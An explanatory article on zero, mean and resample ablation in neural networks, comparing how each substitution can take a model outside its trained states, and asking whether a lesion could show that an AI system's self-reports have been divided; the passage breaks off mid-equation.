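# Zero, mean and resample ablation, and whether a lesion can show that an AI system's reports have been divided

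## What does it mean to lesion a neural network, and what could that show about unity?

Ablation, also called lesioning, is a method for finding out what the parts of an artificial neural network do. A researcher runs the network, replaces the activity of one part with another value, and compares the output with the intact network's output. The word "ablation" comes from surgery, where it means the removal of tissue. Researchers mostly use ablation to find out which parts of a network a given task depends on. They less often use it to test whether a well-placed lesion could divide an AI system that answers questions about its own internal states, so that it gives two separate sets of answers instead of one.

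The human model for this idea is an operation sometimes used to treat severe epilepsy, in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the tract of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who sees the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient says only "dog", draws a fire with the left hand, and never reports a hot dog.

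### Activations, components and the residual stream

A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. Activations are the outputs of the network's parts, and they change with each input. A component is any part whose activation a researcher can replace. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, give as examples a single neuron, a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted combination of many neurons' outputs), an attention head and an entire layer. The researcher chooses the component, and it may not do a single job that can be named.

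Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. This list is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. At the start it holds little more than the identity of the token. Each layer then reads the list, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. If x₀ is the starting list and f₁, f₂ and so on are the contributions of successive layers, then after n layers the stream holds

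xₙ = x₀ + f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ

and the model reads its prediction of the next token off the final sum.

Attention heads, which work in parallel within a layer, move information from one token's stream to another's, so the stream for the word "it" can carry information about the noun that "it" stands for. MLP layers sit between the attention layers and transform each token's stream separately.

This design makes a model hard to divide. Every later layer can read what a head writes to the stream unless some layer deletes it. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has 100 times more neurons before it than it has dimensions. Layers can send different information to different later layers by writing along different directions in the stream, so separate lines of communication may well exist, but they do not form a visible bundle of fibres that a researcher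 could find by looking.

### An experiment on a running network

Let M be the model, x an input, and A(x) the activation of the chosen component on that input. To ablate the component, the researcher runs M on x but sets the component to some other value a. Li and Janson write this M_A(x, a), and they require that nothing else about the model change. The weights stay as training left them. Whatever comes before the component in the calculation comes out as usual, and whatever comes after it recomputes from the altered value by its ordinary rules. The size of the effect is a difference,

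Δ = P(M with A ablated) − P(M),

where P is a measure of error, so that a large Δ means the model does much worse without the component's normal output.

GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". A researcher can replace the output of one attention head, run the same sentence again, and measure how far the model's score for "John" falls relative to its score for "Mary". The replacement affects only that run, so researchers can test thousands of different lesions on the same intact network, which does not heal or relearn between them unless someone retrains it.

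*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the purpose of ablation as "deleting" a causal pathway. The quotation marks are warranted because later layers still need a value where the component's output used to be. Researchers usually substitute zero, the component's average activation, or its activation on a different input.

### The reporting system

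The reporting system consists of the processes that turn internal contents into answers about them, such as statements, confidence ratings or choices between two options. In a language model these processes have no obvious location, because the model produces every sentence, whether about itself or about the weather, by predicting the next token. The reporting system in a language model is therefore whatever part of the computation makes an internal content available for an answer.

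There is evidence that the representations a language model can report differ from its others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces a technique for finding the representations that dispose a model to say a given word now or later. When Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting, the technique picked up "halfway" and "done", words that appear in neither the prompt nor the model's output. When such representations are suppressed, a model still speaks fluently and parses its input, but it struggles with more complex internal reasoning. So a model seems to reason with some of the contents it can report. A lesion that damages reporting in such a model will probably also impair some of its reasoning, which can look like a general decline.

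A designer can also build the separation into the system. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) gives an artificial agent a "self-model", a component that compresses its internal states into a summary. The experiment tests the same trained agent with the summary intact and with it replaced by zeros, leaving the pathway that chooses the agent's actions unchanged. The lesion is meant to impair the agent's judgements of its own confidence while leaving it able to perform its task. Such a lesion separates reporting from acting. A lesion that divided the reporting system itself would leave two sets of reportable content intact but prevent the system from combining them in one answer.

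### Access unity and phenomenal unity

Bayne and Chalmers (2003), in *What is the Unity of Consciousness?*, distinguish two kinds of unity that matter here. Two mental states with contents P and Q have access unity if the conjunction "P and Q" is available for report, reasoning and the deliberate control of behaviour. Someone who looks at a book while in pain can mention the book and the pain together, and can search the book for a remedy. The states have access unity as long as the person could use both contents together, even if they are not doing so. A test of access unity therefore has to ask a question that requires both contents, because failing to mention the combination unprompted is only weak evidence that it is unavailable.

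Two experiences are phenomenally unified if there is something it is like to have both at once, and if this joint experience includes each of them. Seeing the book while feeling the pain, for example, is one experience with two parts. Bayne and Chalmers distinguish this from subject unity, which requires only that both experiences belong to one subject. Experiences that one subject has at the same time are subject-unified by definition, but the claim that they also form a single larger experience is substantive.

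A system can have one kind of unity without the other. Suppose P and Q can reach speech and action only through a narrow channel, and each nearly fills it. Then either can get through alone, but both can't get through together. Bayne and Chalmers find a likely case in a 1960 experiment by the psychologist George Sperling. He flashed a grid of three rows of four letters for 250 milliseconds, then played a tone indicating which row to report. People got an average of 3.3 of the 4 letters right, whichever row the tone indicated. When asked for the whole grid, they got only 4.5 of the 12. They could access any one row but not all three together, yet there is little reason to think their visual experience was divided into rows.

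One could object that viewers had access to the whole grid until reporting destroyed their access to part of it. Bayne and Chalmers grant that the data allow this. Their conclusion needs only that their own reading is coherent, because if access can coherently fail while experience stays intact, a failure of experience can't be inferred from a failure of access.

After ablating a component, a researcher always measures an output, such as an answer or a choice. Lesions therefore give direct evidence only about access unity, and drawing conclusions about experience requires a theory. *An information integration theory of consciousness* proposes that consciousness depends on how much information a system integrates. In its simplified model of a brain, cutting the links between the two "hemispheres" replaces one highly integrated complex with two smaller ones, which under the theory is a split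 in consciousness. A reader who rejects the theory learns nothing about experience from the same cut. Someone who thinks unity is only joint access will see no further question about unity once the facts about access are settled.

The human evidence does not settle which of these views is right. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a joint review by researchers who disagree on the answer, reports a consensus that the evidence is insufficient to say whether consciousness in split-brain patients is split. Unlike people's capacity for experience, that of AI systems is very much in dispute, so a claim that a lesion has divided an AI system's reports is best taken as a claim about access.

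### Disconnection and degradation

After a clean disconnection, two sets of contents each remain usable but can no longer be used together. A couple baking a cake by telephone would be in a similar position if the line went dead while one was at home looking in the fridge and the other was at work with the recipe. Each could still answer any question about what was in front of them, but neither could say whether there were enough eggs, because that depends on both the fridge and the recipe.

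Generic degradation is a broad loss of performance in a system that remains one system. It is like one person who has both the fridge and the recipe but hasn't slept for two nights. This person may also fail to say whether there are enough eggs, because they miscounted them, misread the recipe or lost track halfway. Questions that combine two facts are often harder than questions about one, so exhaustion may affect the combined question first and look for a while like a dead telephone line. Both cases produce failure on the combined question, and we can begin to tell them apart only by comparing the answers about the eggs alone and the recipe alone.

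A neural network can show the first pattern. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a small language model whose modules communicate only through one shared channel. One module reads records of who holds which object, and another reads records of where each person is. Answering "Where is the football?" requires both. Four trained versions of the model answered 98% of such questions correctly when intact. When the researchers set everything the modules received through the channel to zero, accuracy on these questions fell by 69 to 78 percentage points, while accuracy on questions that need only one set of records fell by 2.3 points at most. The model could still use each set of records separately but had lost the means of combining them.

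This is about as clean as a disconnection gets, in a network with a single known channel. With the channel shut, the model gets roughly 20 to 30% of the combined questions right. He and Wu calculate that the best possible guesser, given only the answering module's own records, would get between 46.5% and 52.9%. Missing information therefore accounts for a fall to about half, but the trained model fell well below that. A likely reason is that the network was trained with the channel open, so it never had to learn to guess sensibly with the channel shut.

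The experiment has a second limit, which He and Wu point out themselves. A drop after the cut shows that information flows through the channel but not where it is combined, because the first module might send the name of the person holding the football for the second to look up or, in a differently built network, a finished answer for the second to repeat.

### When the lesion creates the symptom

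The problem with the shut channel is a mild case of a more general one, which is that interventions can put a network into an off-distribution state, meaning an internal state, or a combination of activations, that natural inputs do not produce. Training shapes a network's weights on the states that do occur and doesn't guarantee how the network will behave in others. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, observe that researchers who run such experiments assume the states they create are realistic for the network, often without testing this. Some experiments have multiplied internal values by as much as 15.

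A replacement of ordinary size can cause the same trouble if it contradicts its surroundings. Suppose a model is reading a sentence about a cat, and a researcher replaces one attention head's output with its output from a sentence about a ship. The rest of the residual stream still carries information about the cat, so the later layers receive a mixture that perhaps no sentence in training ever produced. Li and Janson warn that such conflicting information can make later activations incoherent, and that performance then suffers for a reason that has little to do with what the missing component contributed.

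This problem especially affects reports about internal states. Suppose that after a lesion a model says it is confident in answer to one question and says it has no idea in answer to the next. Two disconnected stores of information, each feeding some of the answers, would produce this behaviour. So would one undivided system whose later layers are processing contradictory input, and its answers could be just as fluent. The severity of the contradiction depends in part on what the researcher substitutes for the lesioned component's output. Miller and colleagues note that zeros and random noise can both take a model significantly outside its usual range of states.

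## What does each method put in place of the missing activation?

A toy example helps compare the values researchers substitute for a component's output. Suppose a component reads driving directions and outputs a = 9 for "left" and a = 11 for "right", which occur equally often. Two later parts of the network, called readers here, use this number. The left–right reader computes a − 10, which gives −1 for left and +1 for right. The scaling reader takes an unrelated quantity b, such as a road toll mentioned in the same text, and multiplies it by a/10, so a toll of 50 becomes 45 or 55. A second component elsewhere in the network, c, always has the same value as a.

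We can write any activation as an average plus a part that depends on the input:

A(x) = μ + d(x)

Here μ is the component's average activation over a chosen set of reference inputs, and d(x) is its activation on input x minus μ. In the toy example, μ is 10 and d is −1 or +1. Only d carries information about the turn, but the scaling reader depends on the 10.

Let X′ be an input drawn at random from the reference inputs, independently of x. In the notation M_A(x, a), which means running the model on x with the component set to a, the three standard methods are:

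- Zero ablation: M_A(x, 0)
- Mean ablation: M_A(x, μ)
- Resample ablation: M_A(x, A(X′)), which equals M_A(x, μ + d(X′))

Zero ablation removes both the activation's average and the part that depends on the input. Mean ablation removes only the input-dependent part. Resample ablation keeps the average but replaces the input-dependent part with that of another input.

| Method | Left–right reader (a − 10) | Scaling reader, toll of 50 | a − c |
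|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | −1 or +1, always correct | 45 or 55 | 0 |
| Zero | −10 | 0 | −9 or −11 |
| Mean | 0 | 50 | −1 or +1 |
| Resample | −1 or +1, correct half the time | 45 or 55 | 0 in half the trials, −2 or +2 in the rest |

### Zero ablation

Setting a to zero makes the left–right reader output −10, which is ten times as large as anything it normally outputs. The negative sign means "left", although the researcher meant to convey no direction. The scaling reader outputs 0 whatever the toll was. A researcher who then asked the network about the turn and the toll would find both gone, and could easily conclude that the component had carried both or that the whole network had deteriorated.

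Zero is a sensible choice in a model with no MLP layers. Apart from a rescaling step, the final scores in such a model are a sum of terms from the different attention heads. If the researcher keeps every head looking at the same tokens as before, deleting one head only subtracts its terms from the sum. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If "Mr Brown" appeared earlier in a text, such a head makes "Brown" more likely after the next "Mr". The researchers removed heads from small models and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In the small models with no MLP layers, almost all of this improvement appeared to come from induction heads.

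This argument doesn't apply to networks with MLP layers. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head might "break" neurons in an MLP layer by shifting the baseline they work from, even if the head had no meaningful role in the task. The scaling reader is a simple case of this. They also found that removing most of the other heads seemed to increase the models' in-context learning. They attribute this to the damage making ordinary prediction worse, which left more tokens for pattern-copying to help with. A rise in a score after a lesion may therefore reflect how researchers defined the score.

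Researchers still use zero ablation on recent models. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, zeroed small groups of attention heads, usually five to ten, in two sizes of a model trained to reason step by step. In the version with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing heads they had identified with trivia questions reduced the scores on all four mathematics and science tests to 0, including a score of 66.2 on a set of mathematics competition problems. In the version with 7 billion parameters, the same kind of lesion lowered the competition score only from 81.9 to 79.5, and two other scores went up. The scores of 0 could mean that the smaller model's heads carried information that every task needs, or that they supplied a constant that later layers relied on, as the scaling reader relies on the 10.

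One check is to zero randomly chosen heads too. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the heads of interest with an equal number of random ones. This shows how much damage comes from zeroing that many heads anywhere, but the comparison is fair only if the random heads' average activations are about as far from zero as those of the heads of interest.

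Where the researcher puts the zero also matters. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes setting a head's attention weights to zero. These weights determine how much the head takes from each token. The head's output is a sum weighted by them, so it becomes zero too. In an intact head, the weights can never all be zero because they add up to one.

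### Mean ablation

Setting a to 10 makes the left–right reader output 0, which favours neither direction. The scaling reader outputs a toll of 50, within its normal range of 45 to 55. The lesion now removes the turn and spares the toll, as the researcher intended. But a value of 10 never occurs naturally, because the component outputs only 9 and 11. It is also inconsistent with c on every trial, though by much less than a zero is.

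In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues gave an early argument for using the mean. They identified a circuit of 26 attention heads that is mostly responsible for how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Mary, John and the store. They objected to zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later parts of the model may rely on the average activation as an implicit constant. Zero ablation had also given them noisy results. Mean ablation removes information that varies between the reference inputs, such as which name a head outputs, but keeps what the inputs have in common, such as the fact that the head outputs a name.

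Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023), in *Circuit Breaking*, give a related reason. If a reader can't have the component's actual value, the mean is the most general estimate of it, whereas a zero may be so unusual that it acts as a strong signal of its own. They searched 11,611 connections in GPT-2 small for a few to ablate to make its output less toxic. Ablating 12 connections with zeros lowered the average toxicity score of its continuations from 0.453 to 0.328, and ablating 84 with means lowered it to 0.280. Each zero may have done more damage, but the two searches also weighted the toxic examples differently, so we can't tell from these results.

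The choice between zero and mean ablation matters more the further μ is from zero. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, plotted the activations of neurons in attention layers and found that most cluster around zero. For those neurons, zero and mean ablation are nearly the same. A minority cluster elsewhere, and one neuron they plotted has two peaks, neither at zero, like the component in the toy example. They propose replacing a neuron's activation with its most common value, which avoids values that fall between two peaks. In the toy example, however, 9 and 11 are equally common, and using either would mean choosing "left" or "right".

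### Choosing the reference inputs

A component's mean activation depends on which inputs the researcher averages over. If all the reference inputs in the toy example were right turns, the mean would be 11. The left–right reader would then output +1 on every trial, so the lesion would appear harmless on right turns but would make the reader wrong on every left turn. With three right turns for every left turn, the mean would be 10.5 and the reader's output would be biased towards "right".

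In Wang and colleagues' task, every sentence mentions one name twice, and the model can use the repetition to identify the other name as the answer. If they had averaged over these sentences, the mean would have kept some of the information that a name was repeated, because that is true of every sentence. They instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names, such as one in which Gary and Nora go to the store and Naomi buys flowers. They also computed a separate mean for each sentence template, because the fifth word, for instance, may be a verb in one template and a noun in another.

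Mean and resample ablation keep whatever is constant across the reference inputs. Miller and colleagues see this as an advantage because researchers can then study one language task without also disrupting grammar. It also means that "we mean-ablated this head" is an incomplete description without the reference inputs. Miller and colleagues compared the methods of seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two made all the same choices, such as the replacement value, the token positions and the kind of component.

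The choice of reference inputs also affects lesions of self-report. Suppose a researcher wants to remove the information that marks a question as being about the model, and averages activations over 1,000 questions about the model's own confidence. Because all of these questions are about the model, that information may be constant across them and remain in the mean. The reference set would need to include questions about other things, preferably in similar wording.

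### Resample ablation and causal scrubbing

Resample ablation takes the replacement from a randomly chosen donor input. The toy component still outputs 9 or 11, but its output no longer depends on the instruction. The left–right reader answers at full strength on every trial and is wrong half the time. The scaling reader keeps the toll within its normal range. But when the donor's direction differs from the original, a is 9 while c is 11, or the reverse, and neither combination occurred in training. If the network used a to answer one question and c to answer another, it would report "left" once and "right" once, even though the researcher had not cut any connection between the two components.

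The argument for resampling comes from *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research for testing explanations of how a network works. When researchers say that a component "doesn't matter" for a task, they usually mean that the task may depend on the component having its usual range of values, but not on which value goes with which input. Resampling tests this directly because it preserves the range and breaks the link with the input. Researchers rarely mean that nothing uses the component's output at all. They could test that stronger claim by replacing the output with an enormous number, but doing so would break almost any model.

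Redwood Research objects that both zeros and means take the model outside its normal states in an unprincipled way, can change performance unpredictably, and remove variation. A component held at its mean contributes only a constant. A part of the network might work well with a constant input but badly with a varying one, and mean ablation would hide this.

Causal scrubbing extends resampling from single components to whole explanations. It has three steps:

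1. The researcher writes the explanation as a diagram showing which parts of the network compute which quantities, and which parts are irrelevant.
2. Working back from the output, the algorithm replaces each activation with one from a random input that the explanation treats as equivalent. Where a part is supposed to be irrelevant, any input will do.
3. The researcher measures how much of the original performance is left. If the explanation is right, these replacements should do little harm.

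In the toy network, one explanation might be that the left–right reader uses a only to distinguish left from right. This permits replacing the 9 from one left turn with the 9 from another, which changes nothing, so the explanation passes. Another explanation might be that the toll doesn't depend on a. This permits any replacement, and a toll that was 45 will sometimes be 55. The loss of performance shows that the explanation is only roughly true.

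Redwood Research tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Three versions of an explanation preserved 88%, 84% and 72% of performance, and the most detailed version preserved the least. A simple explanation of pattern-copying in a two-layer language model preserved 35%, and a revised one preserved 86%. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and an explanation may pass the test even if it leaves out something important. In a later comment, one of the researchers admitted they were "pretty confused" about how to interpret the numbers it produces.

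When several supposedly irrelevant parts feed the same later part, the algorithm takes all their replacements from one donor input. The choice of donors also matters in ordinary resampling. In the toy network, a and c would still agree if a researcher replaced both from one donor, but they would disagree half the time if the researcher replaced only a or used a separate donor for each. Researchers describing a resampling experiment therefore need to state which components shared a donor.

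A description of resample ablation also needs to include the source of the donors. Pochinkov and colleagues tried three sources: random characters, random tokens and text generated by another model. Mistral 7B predicted the next token correctly 60.1% of the time when intact. When they replaced the activations of half its attention neurons, accuracy fell to 27.0%, 26.1% and 17.9% respectively. Generated text, the most natural of the three, did the most harm, but random characters did the most when they replaced 90% of the neurons. None of the donors came from the inputs on which they tested the model, so their method differs from resampling as defined above, although it has the same name.

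### Averaging activations and averaging effects

Resampling many times and averaging the results gives the same answer as mean ablation if everything after the component is linear, meaning that it only adds and multiplies by fixed numbers. Otherwise the two usually differ, because mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the model once, while repeated resampling runs the model many times and then averages the results.

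The left–right reader is itself linear. Mean ablation makes it output 0, and the average of its resampled outputs, −1 and +1, is also 0. The difference appears when we measure error. Suppose we take the squared difference between the reader's output in the ablated network and its output in the intact one. After mean ablation, the reader is off by 1 on every trial, so the average error is 1. After resampling, it is off by 0 in half the trials and by 2 in the other half, so the average is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. After zero ablation, the error is 81 for left turns and 121 for right turns, for an average of 101. If σ² is the variance of the activation, which is 1 here, the general results for a reader of this kind are:

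- Zero: μ² + σ²
- Mean: σ²
- Resample: 2σ²

All three methods remove the same information about the turn. Zero ablation does a hundred times as much measured damage as mean ablation because the average activation is large. Resampling does twice as much as mean ablation because it gives the reader a direction from another example, while mean ablation gives it none.

Averages can also hide a difference in confidence. Suppose a last step turns the reader's output into a probability, with 0 giving 50% for each direction, and −1 or +1 giving 99% for the direction it indicates. Nobody could do better than 50% accuracy after either lesion. But the usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, is 0.69 after mean ablation and averages 2.31 after resampling, because the loss is high when the model is 99% sure of the wrong answer. The average probability given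 to the right answer is 50% in both cases, so a researcher studying a model's reports of its confidence should keep the individual runs to distinguish a model that is unsure every time from one that is certain but wrong half the time.

Resampling also gives variable results in real models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers of a language model with 7 billion parameters, taking replacements from 15 other prompts for each run. They measured how much the ablated layer pushed the model towards the word it had originally favoured. This push fell to about zero on average, but varied substantially between replacements. The result of a single resampled run may therefore depend as much on the donor as on the ablated component.

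### Total and partial ablation

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the replacement value is statistically independent of the input, and partial if it can depend on the input. Zero, mean and resample ablation are all total. So is optimal ablation, which uses the constant that harms performance least. A total ablation removes any information in the component's output that distinguishes this input from others, but it may keep information that all inputs share.

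Adding Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) only partly removes the activation, because the original value is still in the sum. If the toy component receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a reader can still tell 9 from 11 almost perfectly. With a standard deviation of 5, values such as 3 and 17 become common, but a reader that guesses "right" whenever the value is above 10 is still correct about 58% of the time. Redwood Research warns that noise may have no effect when it is small compared with the activation. Even noise that disturbs the network considerably may not fully remove the information.

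Counterfactual replacement takes the activation from an input that resembles the original but lacks or changes the relevant fact. For the sentence about Mary and John, a common choice is the same sentence with three random names. This usually causes less conflict with the rest of the network than a random donor does, because most of the words match. But the replacement depends on the original sentence, so it may still help the model. Wang and colleagues' separate mean for each template is also partial by this definition across all their templates, because it indicates which template the input came from, information they kept on purpose. Counterfactuals take ingenuity to construct, and Li and Janson doubt that every task has suitable ones. For example, a question about how confident a model is in its last answer has no obvious neutral counterpart.

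A counterfactual can even keep all the information it was meant to remove. Suppose a researcher replaces *a* with its value for the opposite turn, so that left gives 11 and right gives 9. The left–right reader is now wrong every time. With a total ablation, it could do no worse than chance on average. But the component still carries all the information about the turn, with the labels reversed, and a part of the network that learned to swap them could recover it.

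Researchers can vary the size of such a swap. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) reports swaps between paired prompts at doses k from 1/4 to 4, and defines λ = 1 − 2k. In the toy example, moving one value k times the distance to the other multiplies d by λ. A dose of 1/2 sets a to 10, as mean ablation does. A dose of 1 exchanges 9 and 11. A dose of 4 turns 9 into 17, far outside the component's normal range. Resampling is equivalent to choosing a dose of 0 or 1 at random on each trial.

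A researcher can also remove one direction from a larger activation and leave the rest alone. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that trained simple classifiers to detect a piece of information in a language model's activations, and then projected the activations so that the classifiers could no longer find it. If h is the whole activation and v is a direction of length 1, the basic operation is

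h′ = h − (h · v)v

where h · v is the amount of h that lies along v. This is zero ablation of a single direction. If that amount were normally 9 or 11, the projection would set it to 0, and the scaling reader would lose the toll just as before. To avoid this, the researcher can subtract only the departure from the average activation m:

h′ = h − ((h − m) · v)v

The amount along v then stays at its average of 10, so this is a mean ablation of that direction. The other directions still vary with the input, and if any of them also distinguishes left from right, the network can still use it.

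## How does ablation take a network outside its trained states, and when does that mislead?

There are three ways an ablation can put a network into a state that no input produces. The replacement value may be unnatural, as when a researcher sets the toy component to 0 although it only ever outputs 9 or 11. A natural value may be part of an unnatural combination, as when a resampled component outputs 9 while its twin elsewhere outputs 11. Or the altered component may look ordinary while a later part of the network takes a value it never normally would. A researcher can find an unnatural value by looking at the component alone, but has to look at other components to find an unnatural combination, and follow the rest of the computation to find an unnatural value later in the network.

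### Natural values in unnatural combinations

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping parts of natural states will sometimes produce an unnatural one, for almost any shape that the natural states can form. Their simplest case has only two activations, so each state is a point on a sheet of paper. Suppose the natural states for some class of inputs fill a circle with centre c and radius r, and take two of them, c + u and c + v. A patch that keeps the first coordinate of one and the second coordinate of the other lands at

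c + (u₁, v₂), at a distance of √(u₁² + v₂²) from the centre.

If one state lies at the right-hand edge and the other at the top, u is (r, 0) and v is (0, r). The patch is then at a distance of √(r² + r²) = r√2, about 41% further out than any natural state. Each of its coordinates occurs in natural states, but no natural state has both.

The general version of the proof covers any number of activations. Swapping activation values between natural states always produces another natural state only if every value of each activation can occur with every value of the others. Among convex shapes (those without dents or holes), only a box with its sides parallel to the axes meets this condition. The proof applies directly to resample ablation of part of a layer, which is a swap of this kind.

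The proof shows only that some swaps take the network outside its natural states. If the states are spread evenly over the circle, a swap between two random states lands outside it with probability 1/2 − 4/π², or a little over 9%. Real networks have thousands of activations rather than two, so a swap can break many more relationships.

Grant and colleagues also measured how far three common interventions move real language models from their natural states. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they added the average difference between two conditions to the residual stream. In the same model, they replaced states with reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses a state as a small number of features. They also tested distributed alignment search, which learns which directions in a state to swap so that the output changes as the researcher predicts. For each method, they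 compared the distance between the sets of altered and natural states with the distance between two sets of natural states. The altered states were further away in all three cases, even though such interventions often change a model's behaviour exactly as intended. Grant and colleagues say this doesn't by itself make the methods invalid.

### Very large, nearly constant activations

Setting a single activation to an unnatural value can do enormous damage. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a handful of activations in the residual stream are thousands of times larger than the others. In LLaMA2-7B, a language model from Meta, the largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts and hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 141, while a typical activation is about 0.2 in size. These activations occur at the same two places in a token's list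 of numbers, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break, whatever the text is about.

The researchers replaced the massive activations, usually four numbers, at the layer where they first appear and let the rest of the model run normally. Setting them to zero raised perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between, from 5.47 to infinity on Wikipedia text. It also reduced average accuracy on five tests of reasoning and comprehension from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the activations to their means left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%.

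These activations carry very little information about the text. Like the toy component's 10, they mainly supply a constant that later layers need.

As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of typical activations, which did no damage. Like zeroing random attention heads, this control matches the number of activations but not the size of the change. The largest massive activation changed by about 2,557 and a typical activation by about 0.2.

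Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on many more models. Some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text were:

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Massive activations set to mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
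| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

Replacing massive activations with their means was nearly harmless in all the models tested, even though the means came from a different collection of texts. Zeroing them ruined some models and barely affected others. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models zeroing would damage, so a researcher can't easily predict its effect on a new model.

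A few numbers matter so much partly because of normalisation. Before each layer reads a token's list of numbers, the model divides the whole list by its overall size. If a list contains one value of 1,000 and 99 values of 1, normalisation turns the large value into about 10 and each of the others into about 0.01, so the layer receives nearly the same input whatever the small values are. If a researcher sets the large value to 0, each of the other 99 becomes about 1 after normalisation, a hundred times larger than the layer normally receives, even though the researcher didn't change them directly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that massive activations and normalisation together give the model near-constant states that work like extra parameters.

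The effects of an ablation can reach every later layer. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to a few tokens, such as the first, regardless of meaning. These tokens are called attention sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment on LLaMA3 8B that removed what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. This eliminated the massive activations, and no attention sinks formed in any later layer. Someone who recorded only the final output would see a broad decline and have no reason to connect it to a change in attention.

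Weakening a mechanism can also have the opposite effect to removing it. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that removing attention sinks completely makes a model worse, while moderately weakening them makes it better. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models without massive activations, or without attention sinks, that predicted text just as well. The collapse after zeroing therefore shows what a particular trained model came to rely on, which the task may not require.

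A lesion of this kind can also make a model erratic. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, zeroed the four largest activations in a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Accuracy fell from 63.5% to 26.0%, and the share of predictions that stayed the same under tiny, deliberately harmful changes to the input fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Zeroing four random activations left the two figures at 63.7% and 57.3%. They argue that very large activations keep a state well away from the thresholds at which neurons switch on and off, so small changes rarely flip them. Such instability could lead an undivided model to give contradictory answers to two wordings of the same question about itself.

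### Departures that later computation ignores

An unnatural state does no harm if nothing later in the network responds to what is unnatural about it. Suppose the next part of the network multiplies the state h by a matrix of weights W. The null space of W is the set of changes v for which Wv = 0, and for any such change

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

If part of a network adds two activations, for example, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 doesn't change the result. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless. They extend the idea from one matrix to all the computation that follows the intervention. If ψ is that computation, a change v is behaviourally null when ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every natural state x under consideration.

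A departure from the trained states can be harmless without lying in the null space of any matrix. For example, if later computation depends only on a number's sign, doubling that number won't change the output, even if it produces a combination of values that never occurs naturally.

Whether a departure is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to claim. In the example of the two activations, the sum is unaffected but both terms have changed, so a claim about what one term contributes would be wrong. It also depends on which other components read the activation. A value of 17 from the toy component still counts as "right" for a reader that checks only whether it is above 10, but the scaling reader would turn a toll of 50 into 85.

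### Hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues call a departure from a network's trained states pernicious if it makes the network work through a hidden pathway, or if it causes a change in behaviour that appears only in some other context. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or larger circuit that does not affect the output on natural inputs of the relevant kind but does after the intervention.

They give an example small enough to check by hand. A network reads four activations and answers "A" if the combined output of three units is above zero, and "B" otherwise. The third unit adds the first two activations, subtracts the last two, and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. On every natural input it outputs 0. A researcher tries to change the answer from B to A by adding the average difference between the two classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes the natural B state (0,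 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A", as the researcher predicted. But the first two units output 0, and the whole score of 0.5 comes from the third unit, which natural A inputs never activate.

The other natural B state is (0, 0, 1, 1). Adding the same vector to it also produces the answer "A", this time through the first unit, which some natural A inputs do use. Because both interventions produce the same answer, only the activity of the three units shows that they worked differently.

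Ablation can create the same problem by breaking a cancellation. In another of their examples, a decision depends on whether

y = h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2

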